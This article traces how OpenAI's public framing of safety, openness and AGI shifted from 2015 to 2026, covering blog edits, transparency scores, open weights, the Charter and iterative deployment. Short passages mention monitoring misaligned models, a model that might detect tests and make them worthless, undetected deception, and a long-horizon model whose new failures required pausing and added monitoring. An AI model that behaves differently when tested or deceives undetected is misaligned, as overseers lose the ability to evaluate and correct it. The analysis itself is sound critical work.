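# How the OpenAI blog's framing of safety, openness and AGI changed, 2015 to 2026

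## What is the OpenAI blog, and how reliable a record is it?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others as a non-profit research lab. It is now a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns a minority of it.

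OpenAI (2015) announced its existence on its own website on 11 December 2015, in a post by Brockman and Sutskever. The site now carries research, product launches, company announcements and arguments about policy. Because the posts are public and dated, researchers and journalists use them to trace how the company's views changed. How well that works depends partly on which pages count as the blog, who sorts them, and whether a page dated 2015 still has its 2015 text.

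Some terms recur in the posts:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI): in OpenAI's *Charter*, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Superintelligence: AI far more capable than humans in most fields.
- Recursive self-improvement: AI systems developing successively more capable AI systems.
- Alignment: getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value.
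- The Charter: OpenAI's April 2018 statement of the principles by which it would pursue its mission. Its stop-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.
- Our Principles: five principles that Altman published on the site on 26 April 2026, which Euronews (2026) covered the next day.
- Iterative deployment: releasing successive AI systems to the public and using the lessons to make later ones safer.
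- Open weights: a trained model's parameters, in a form that anyone can download and run.
- System card: a document that OpenAI releases with a model to report its safety tests and known risks.
- Preparedness Framework: OpenAI's own rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need.

### From research blog to company site

An early, undated copy of OpenAI's "About" page, from when the lab had 60 researchers and engineers, shows a menu with Research, Systems, About and Blog. The blog had its own address, blog.openai.com, and a narrow purpose. OpenAI wrote that it would "release blog posts to communicate our research".

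By January 2023 the blog had moved to openai.com/blog. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of dated web pages, captured the blog's index on 12 January, and a mirror of that capture preserves the full list. It contains 168 posts, from the founding announcement to a paper on disinformation published on 11 January. Nearly every post had one or more labels. The common labels were "Research" and "Announcements", and the others included "API" (the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models) and small categories such as "Scholars" and "Events", but there was no "Safety" label.

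The next change, from /blog/ to /index/ addresses, is harder to date but probably happened between March 2024 and September 2025. A post of 5 March 2024, in which OpenAI (2024) answered a lawsuit by Musk, still has a /blog/ address and the newer label "Company". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, cite archived copies of the site that show separate /news and /research lists in July and August 2025, and individual posts under /index/ by September. The move was not complete even then, since some policy posts still had /global-affairs/ addresses in November 2025.

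Under the new layout, a post's address no longer shows what kind of post it is. OpenAI's site map for publications has one list page under /research and another under /news, but the posts themselves, whether from 2017 or 2022, are all under /index/. The site map also gives a "last modified" time for each page, but these times would not reveal whether an old post had been rewritten. Three research posts from 2017 and one from 2022 all have times within the same four minutes of 2 May 2026, which looks like a bulk technical update.

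### Two lists compared

The January 2023 index of the whole blog has 26 entries for 2022, of which 13 had the "Research" label. The nearest equivalent for late 2026 is a copy of OpenAI's research index stored on 1 December 2026, which has nine entries, given as short descriptions without titles or dates. Because this newer list covers only what OpenAI chose to call research, it is fairer to compare it with the 13 "Research" posts than with all 26 entries.

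| List | Technical research | Safety or policy statements | Product news | Company news | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All blog posts from 2022 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| 2022 posts with the label "Research" | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Research index, December 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Each post is counted by the main thing it offers: a method or result (research), a position on risk or conduct (a statement), or something to use (product news). Many posts could fit more than one category. The ChatGPT announcement was labelled both "Research" and "Announcements", but it counts as product news because it launched a service. "Introducing Text and Code Embeddings" also counts as product news because it describes a feature for developers. The first post on DALL·E 2, an image generator that went into beta three months later, counts as research, as does the post on Whisper, a speech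 recognition model. "DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations" is about safety but counts as research because it explains a technique. "Our Approach to Alignment Research" counts as a statement because it sets out a plan. Sorting the doubtful cases differently could give anywhere from 6 to 11 research posts out of the 26.

The same is true of 2026. A post on layered monitoring for misaligned models counts as a safety statement, though it may well be technical. One of the two product entries is about the release of the GPT-6.2 models, and the other is about engineers using ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

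By these counts, about two thirds of what OpenAI calls research was technical research in both years, though nine entries are far too few to establish a trend. I put more weight on the kind of research, if the short descriptions are reliable.

All six research entries from 2026 measure or demonstrate what OpenAI's models can do, including designing proteins, optimising chip circuits, speeding up AI research, and finding and patching 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They also report how the models perform on two new benchmarks. The 2022 list had more posts about how to build and train models, such as "Techniques for Training Large Neural Networks". OpenAI also runs a separate alignment blog, so neither list covers all of its research.

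### Labels and titles that move

OpenAI applies the site's own labels unevenly and changes them afterwards. Counting by label would be much easier, but it would also give 13 research posts for 2022 instead of 9.

In August 2026 OpenAI published two posts about the risks of Astra, a model then in development. It labelled the first, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), only "Security". It labelled the second, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which is about slowing some training, "Company" and "Publication". A count of company announcements or research publications would therefore include the second post, but a count of posts under "Security" or "Safety" would miss it, although safety is its whole subject.

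Old posts also change category. Wilfley and colleagues found that "Planning for AGI and beyond", from February 2023, first had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and later only "Safety". The founding post was an "Announcement" in January 2023 and is now under "Company". In the copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Introducing OpenAI (Founding Announcement, December 2015)*, that label links to the site's list of company announcements. A post on technical goals (OpenAI, 2016) has moved from "Announcements" to "Safety".

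That last move affects any count of safety posts by year. Wilfley and colleagues report that "Safety" tags in the News section appear in 2016, return in 2020 and become regular from 2022. But the January 2023 index had no such label, so OpenAI probably added the early tags years later. Those tags are poor evidence of what OpenAI called safety in 2016, though they do show what it now regards as its safety work.

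Even post titles can change slightly. OpenAI's index of 25 November 2022 lists a post called "New-and-Improved Content Moderation Tooling"; by 12 January the hyphens were gone. A June 2026 post, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), sets out a plan for the company and may have had a larger title change. A news brief with the same date, *Built to benefit everyone* (2026), apparently describes the same post under another title, but the brief is a weak source and it is unclear which title came first.

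### The founding sentence

A more consequential edit removed the word "safely" from the second paragraph of the founding post. On the site today, OpenAI says it believes AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In December 2015 the sentence ended "as is possible safely".

The evidence for the older wording is strong. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted it from a post that had gone up "just a few moments ago". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the announcement with the same ending on launch day. The next day the wording appeared in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which quoted OpenAI's website, and in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). Future Timeline (2015) still used it on 16 December.

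It is less clear when OpenAI changed the sentence, because the shorter version also appears early. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated launch day, has "as possible", and so does Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), from 17 December. Both writers joined separate passages with an ellipsis, so they may have trimmed the ending themselves. But trimming alone would have left "as is possible", and it would be a small coincidence if both writers had independently dropped "is" as well. An edit within the first week therefore seems somewhat more likely than a late one. Outlets that kept the longer version could have been working from the launch text or from each other. The page has no notice of a change, and the date and reason remain unknown.

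The founders cared about this part of the announcement. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote to Altman that the opening section would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In the draft that Altman sent back, the sentence had yet another ending, which said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The wording was still changing in the last days before the launch, so a quick correction after publication is plausible.

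The deleted word also mattered to a dispute at the time. With "safely", the sentence limited how widely AI should spread. Slate Star Codex attacked OpenAI for lacking such a limit, arguing that if a lab gives away its designs, the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone. The edit doesn't mean OpenAI dropped safety, though. The 2016 post on technical goals, as it now stands, gives the mission as building "safe AI" and ensuring its benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", so safety now describes the AI itself and is no longer a condition on sharing it.

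This edit to the founding post is separate from a later, better-known edit to the mission statement in OpenAI's US tax filings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed that statement six times in nine years and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form.

### What a word count can show

The fullest study of the site's language so far is by Wilfley and colleagues, from January 2026. They collected 424 web articles from the News and Research sections, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. They counted words from a library of 75 concepts, grouped related phrases by computer, and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

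Some form of the word "ethics" occurs in 16 of the articles, or 3.8%, and in 31 of the publications, or 17.2%. Most of the 16 articles use it once. The one that uses it most announces a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Only 7 of the 52 Research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" have the word in their text. The site's articles from 2024 mention safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics 7 times.

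The gap between articles and publications is weaker evidence than it looks. Papers and system cards are usually much longer than web posts, so they are more likely to contain any given word at least once. The mentions are often incidental, such as the name of the ETHICS dataset or an example of a request that a model should refuse. Co-authors may also matter, since two of the three publications with the most uses of the word were joint work with outside researchers.

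Growth in mentions over time is similarly hard to interpret, because the yearly counts are raw totals and OpenAI was publishing more. The 2023 index lists 167 posts up to the end of 2022, which leaves up to 257 of the study's 424 articles for the following 31 months, or roughly 100 a year, compared with 26 in 2022. The true increase is probably smaller, since the collection may include pages for older papers that were never in the blog index. But if output did grow nearly fourfold, that alone would explain much of the fivefold jump in mentions of safety that the study reports for 2023 and 2024. The number of posts does not affect the comparison within 2024, when safety was mentioned about a hundred times as often as ethics.

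Counts of the word "policy" can mislead in a different way, because its main meaning on the site changed. Mentions peaked at 143 in the 2017–2018 surge, fell, and rose again to 92 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. The early mentions mostly come from reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and reward, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Later, the word mostly meant usage rules and proposals for regulation. A reader of the totals alone might therefore mistake the early mentions for an interest in government. Wilfley and colleagues found the change by looking at the neighbouring words. They also found a milder shift in "safety", whose uses went from research problems and a test environment called Safety Gym to risk reviews and the name of a board committee.

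From this they conclude that OpenAI engaged in "significant ethics washing", which means using ethics for reputation without letting it constrain decisions. The counts don't establish that. OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, which makes it an odd case of ethics washing in the usual sense, so the charge has to be that talk of safety serves the same purpose. They argue, roughly, that a safety vocabulary favours technical staff and compliance and sidelines questions of justice and affected communities. That is a reasonable description of emphasis, but a claim about motive or conduct needs evidence of what OpenAI did, such as a release it delayed or a safeguard it dropped, compared with what it had written. They leave comparing statements with technical practice to future researchers.

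## Has OpenAI become less open about its research?

An AI company can be open in at least three ways: it can publish research as papers, posts or code; disclose how it built its flagship models, including the data, computing power and training methods; and release open weights. A company might do one without the others, such as publishing dozens of papers on side projects and nothing about its main product, or releasing a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Much of the argument about OpenAI's name doesn't distinguish between these kinds of openness.

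### The promise and the later reasons

In the founding post, OpenAI wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" in any suitable form, including code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) quoted the passage that day in the same words as the current page, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have edited this promise, though it did edit the sentence about distributing AI "safely". The promise was mainly about publishing, which OpenAI encouraged but didn't require, and it didn't mention weights or the details of any particular model.

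OpenAI seems to have been open about its research at first. On its early "About" page, OpenAI wrote that it published "at top machine learning conferences" and released open-source software tools.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote privately to Musk about the Slate Star Codex essay that had attacked OpenAI's openness. Sutskever largely agreed with its criticism. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

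OpenAI released the email in March 2024 in "OpenAI and Elon Musk", its answer to Musk's lawsuit. The email is good evidence that at least one founder planned early on for OpenAI to share less, and that Musk knew and agreed. It doesn't show that the public knew. The founding post encouraged researchers to publish but didn't suggest that openness was partly a way to recruit. OpenAI also chose which emails to release, and this email's interpretation of "open" helped its case.

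OpenAI warned the public more clearly in its April 2018 Charter. It wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 technical report but withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, how it had assembled the training data, and the training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to overtake it. The two reasons overlap somewhat, since details that help a rival catch up may also speed up a race that OpenAI considers dangerous. Even so, OpenAI had said in its Charter that it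 expected to publish less because of safety concerns, and had not mentioned competition as a reason.

### Does OpenAI publish less?

Probably it does for its size, but no public count shows whether the yearly number of papers has fallen.

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study for the research group Epoch, covers 66,175 AI publications from leading companies between January 2010 and June 2023. Google and Microsoft led in total publications and citations. OpenAI stood out for citations per publication, alongside Meta and DeepMind, so its influence did not depend on publishing many papers. The public catalogue used in the study had so little data on OpenAI that the researchers added 82 works by hand. Any trend drawn from that catalogue alone would be unreliable.

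They also checked which companies had invented the techniques used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Those models used OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's. OpenAI's main contributions included work on prompting, which steers a model with examples in its input, and on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This is a useful measure of what a company contributes to the field, but it can't count techniques in models whose makers don't describe them.

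A newer count covers all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and colleagues posted it as a preprint in July 2026. According to the Chinese news report 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), they counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company, and found 2,077, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI alone received almost 40% of all the citations.

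The 40% figure is evidence that OpenAI contributes to science, but it is weaker evidence about how open the company is now. Citations build up over years, so a few famous older papers could account for much of that figure. The comparison also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are public companies and among the largest corporate publishers of AI research.

The same study found that only eight people at OpenAI, out of about 4,500 employees, had published five or more qualifying papers. Many of those employees work on products, sales or infrastructure, but the figure still suggests that publishing hasn't grown with the company. If the early staff of 60 had produced ten papers a year, the same rate per employee today would mean 750 a year. Wilfley and colleagues collected 180 publications spanning almost ten years, and although their collection may be incomplete, the gap is very large.

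Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI publishes in other forms. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told reporters that many AI companies now announce results in blog posts and technical reports because peer review takes months or years. Ioannidis and colleagues didn't count these posts and reports. Ghosh argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

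By that standard, academic AI became more open while OpenAI became more secretive about its main models. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among the experimental papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The figures cover only work that researchers chose to submit, so they don't measure what companies kept to themselves.

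Commercial incentives explain much of the difference. In 许's account, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gives the example of Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays Google to use it. The blog Roughly Daily quotes Abdalla as saying, "It's not the company's job to advance science, right?" That is a fair defence for most start-ups, but a weaker one for OpenAI, which presented itself in 2015 as a research institution free of the need to make money.

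### What OpenAI discloses about its flagship models

The evidence of decline is much stronger here. In the 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its architecture, the mix of training data and the computing power. It gave none of these for GPT-4. When Cottier and colleagues compared the largest training runs, they had to use an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4.

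The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked later changes. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough about a flagship model, whether or not its conduct is good. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model itself and its risks, and 36 on its use after release. Two people score each indicator independently, and companies can contest the result.

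Six companies have had scores in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

OpenAI fell from second of the six companies to second-to-last. Its first score was for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies*. That was already a low baseline, since Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI as its example of companies becoming less transparent. The index began seven months after the GPT-4 report, so it missed what was probably OpenAI's biggest single step away from openness.

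OpenAI's rank also began to fall before its score did. In 2024 its transparency score rose by one point, but it dropped to fourth place because AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Anthropic gained 15.

The 14-point drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from older ones, making some harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it trained for. The average across all companies fell from 58 to 41, though the group of companies changed too. So some of OpenAI's drop is surely due to the new test. But four of the other five companies in the table lost only 2 to 9 points, which suggests that the test doesn't explain all of it.

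If anything, the researchers' method of gathering information favoured OpenAI. In 2023 they used only what was already public, but in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI prepared its own report and could add new information. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic didn't prepare one in 2025, although it discussed its scores with the researchers, and it still scored 11 points higher than OpenAI.

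OpenAI also stopped disclosing some information it had previously shared. In 2024 it named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI had explained how it enforced its usage policies through human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings and suspensions. Wan and colleagues found much less on this in the card for o3, the flagship model in the 2025 edition. The Azure omission hardly matters, since the partnership was well known, but the information on enforcement was useful.

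The total hides a sharp split between topics:

| Topic | OpenAI (o3) | Average of 13 companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties of the training data | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 37% |
| Safeguards in products and for developers | 100% | 75% |

OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into the model, but it was among the best on risks and safeguards. It was one of four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. This roughly matches OpenAI's prediction in its Charter that it would publish less about the science and more about safety.

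OpenAI publishes this safety information mainly in its system cards. These count in its favour, but outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat computing power as a competitive secret. They add that these pressures can't fully explain the lack of disclosure, because IBM earned every point in the same category. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, but not that OpenAI could do it without hurting its business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and sells to businesses that want to know where the data came from. Many of OpenAI's customers are ordinary consumers, who have less use for such details, and its rivals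 would probably learn more from its disclosures than IBM's rivals do from IBM's.

### Weights: closed, then partly open again

OpenAI has released the weights of some models and withheld those of others. It released the full GPT-2 language model in November 2019, at the end of a staged release. In 2020, it withheld the weights of GPT-3 and offered access through its API. It did the same with GPT-3's successors, up to and including o3. During this period, it released the weights of some specialised models, such as Whisper in 2022.

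In January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and open source wasn't the top priority. That August OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and their licence allows commercial use. OpenAI described their architecture and said how much computing time it used to train them, which was more than it had disclosed about GPT-4, but it didn't release the training data.

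Two days later OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without releasing the weights. The gpt-oss release was a real change of policy, but it applied only to models less capable than OpenAI's best. It also couldn't raise OpenAI's score in the 2025 index, because the researchers had chosen o3 as the company's flagship in May.

### Safety research and the dispute over economics

If the Charter's forecast was right, research on safety and policy should have become easier to find. The system cards are not the only evidence of this for safety. In December 2025 OpenAI started its Alignment Research Blog with a post called *Hello World*. OpenAI's researchers described the blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

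With that last phrase, OpenAI also admits that some alignment work had been staying inside the company. The new outlet, OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, has at least produced technical material. For example, researchers there describe LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth checking for safety problems.

The blog drew feedback immediately. In the forum thread *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, OpenAI staff conceded that the first post should have mentioned the company's earlier statement that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that the field might need to slow down. They then added it in a footnote. A lab notebook should be corrected this way, but the footnote isn't marked as a later addition.

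There is evidence that OpenAI has become less open about its research on AI's economic effects. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to people familiar with the matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team was under growing pressure to advocate for OpenAI. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and expanded the scope of its economic research, and described the team's analysis as rigorous.

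The two accounts could both be true, since a company can publish more economics research overall and still hold back the findings it likes least. Most of WIRED's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the decisions were reasonable without seeing the unpublished work. But counting papers or posts can't show whether findings were withheld, and OpenAI's reply about the amount and quality of its research didn't really answer that allegation.

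Of the three kinds of openness, only disclosure about flagship models has clearly declined, first with GPT-4 and probably again by 2025. OpenAI very likely publishes less relative to its size, but there is no good evidence that it publishes less in total. It stopped releasing the weights of its main language models in 2020 and has kept its flagships closed since, but the open models it released in 2025 were more capable than any it had released before, so access to weights has not declined steadily.

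## How did its account of AGI and safety change?

In 2018 OpenAI described AGI as something one project would reach first, and promised to help a careful rival that got close. By 2026 it was describing a series of increasingly capable systems, and said that governments and the rest of society shared responsibility for safety. The Charter and Our Principles show this change most clearly, although OpenAI never said that the newer document replaced the older one.

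### The Charter and Our Principles

OpenAI's Charter uses the term AGI 12 times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is more than twice as long but uses it only twice, once in the mission statement and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". Altman had hinted at a reason on his personal blog that month. According to Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring.

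The lower count isn't a steady trend, though. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki used the term six times and set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". This describes AGI as something for each person to own, rather than as an event for the world to prepare for, as the Charter did.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | Our Principles (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
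| Power | Use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid concentrating power unduly | Resist concentration of power, and have democratic processes as well as AI labs make key decisions |
| OpenAI's own duties | A primary fiduciary duty to humanity, and few conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No equivalent, but an expectation of collaborating with others before going further |
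| Safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe and spread it across the field | Make safe systems, continue alignment research and help society build defences |
| Capability | Stay at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough | Build huge amounts of AI infrastructure and make it much cheaper |
| Sharing research | Publish less over time, but share more on safety, policy and standards | No equivalent |
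| Changes of principle | No equivalent | Explain when, how and why they happen |

The biggest difference is who has to act. Nearly every promise in the Charter is about OpenAI's own conduct. In Our Principles, Altman wrote that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone", suggested that governments may need new economic models, and called for society-wide defences against engineered pathogens. This is partly sensible, since no AI company can run a public health system, but it is hard to hold anyone to a duty that companies, governments and society all share.

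Some of the new material repeats ideas from earlier OpenAI documents. The Charter already warned about concentrated power, and *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) argued that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems. The material on infrastructure is newer. Altman attributed OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes the overall change as a move towards social and economic questions, which seems right.

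### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The clause applied only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

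Even in 2018 this left a lot to OpenAI's judgement, since OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI. The trigger also depends on AGI being a recognisable event. Once OpenAI began to describe the first AGI as one point in a long series, it became much less clear what "success" would mean or when the two years would start.

In February 2023, "Planning for AGI and beyond" still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on shareholders' returns and a non-profit that could override for-profit interests. "Our Principles" includes none of the three, and Euronews took the clause's absence to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

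Under "Resilience", Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is in some ways broader than the missing clause, because it doesn't require a rival to be ahead and it would hold back OpenAI's own work. But Altman was describing an expectation and didn't say what would set off such a period, whereas the clause was a commitment to act under conditions that were at least roughly defined. He also didn't offer to give up the lead to anyone.

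OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the Charter either. A copy of OpenAI's site from 24 June 2026, two months after Our Principles, still includes the Charter. A biography of Altman that OpenAI (2026) posted on its forum on 6 April describes the company as still governed by "its original charter", though that could mean its legal founding document. The clause may therefore still formally apply. Altman promised in Our Principles to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's operating principles, and by that standard he should have explained how Our Principles and the Charter fit together.

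### The mission statement in the tax filings

The best-known evidence that OpenAI retreated from safety comes from its tax filings, where US non-profits state their mission each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions from 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped the part about sharing its plans in 2018. In 2022 it added "safely", so that its mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it kept that wording in 2023. For 2024, in a form filed in 2025, it cut the statement to one sentence and removed "safely", so that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

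"Safely" was in the statement for only two years, although some reference to safe AI had been there from the start. The filing's new sentence is the Charter's mission sentence from April 2018 without the definition of AGI, and OpenAI had already repeated it on its site in 2023 and in March 2025. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's view of safety changed around 2025.

Removing safety from the mission could still matter for accountability. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) linked the deletion to OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, worries that boards are harder to hold to account for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. The new sentence covers safety implicitly, because unsafe AGI wouldn't benefit humanity, but it leaves the board to decide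 how much risk is compatible with that benefit. The Charter follows its mission sentence with a commitment to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", which the filing lacks. OpenAI also removed the phrase about financial return, which may be the more important deletion because the company now has shareholders.

### The argument for iterative deployment

While the mission sentence stayed the same, OpenAI's theory of how to make AGI safe became much more specific. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" the argument runs roughly as follows:

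1. Powerful AI will make the world change faster, and a gradual change is safer than a sudden one.
2. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so nobody can plan for it well in the abstract.
3. Releasing weaker systems first shows how people really use and misuse them.
4. Developers can then correct their mistakes, and the public can adapt and regulate, while the stakes are still fairly low.
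5. This reduces the number of situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right".

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI as a "discontinuous moment", when systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers could only practise for the moment by being very careful with weak systems. OpenAI now expected continuous progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had already expressed this belief in 2023, when it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

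The argument holds only if progress is gradual enough for lessons about one model to apply to the next. OpenAI gave a reason to doubt this in 2023, when it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". In 2025 it added that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Risk can also rise sharply after a small gain in capability. For example, a model that is slightly better than its predecessor at noticing when it is being tested might be the first to make the tests worthless.

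Trial and error also depends on harms being visible and reversible. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice prompts complaints, and its developer can retrain it or take it offline. But deception that nobody detects prompts no complaints, and a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI's 2025 list of possible harms included "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and trial and error is a poor method for irrecoverable harms.

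Finally, people have to learn the lessons and act on them before the next system arrives. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, but it proposed no way to measure either. It also named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a risk of deployment. If each release pushes rivals to move faster, the policy reduces the time it is supposed to provide.

OpenAI accepted limits to the policy. In 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change our plans" if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In 2025 it wrote that a change of plans might mean testing in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI had developed while keeping the AI itself private. Neither post has a threshold for any of these steps,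 though in the 2025 post OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for hard trade-offs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks and gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that existing safety tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of its full sequence of actions, and restored limited access. The company concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

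The case supports a cautious version of the policy. Use by a small group exposed problems that testing had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model because few people had it. But the failures were noticeable and apparently recoverable, so the case doesn't show that the policy would work for harms that are neither noticeable nor recoverable. It is also a better argument for a long period of restricted use than for launching a product to the public and learning from what happens.

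### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI had tried something like restricted release before, with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the language model but withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. In the March 2025 post, OpenAI used this as its example of the discontinuous view, in which a developer treats a weak system with "outsized caution".

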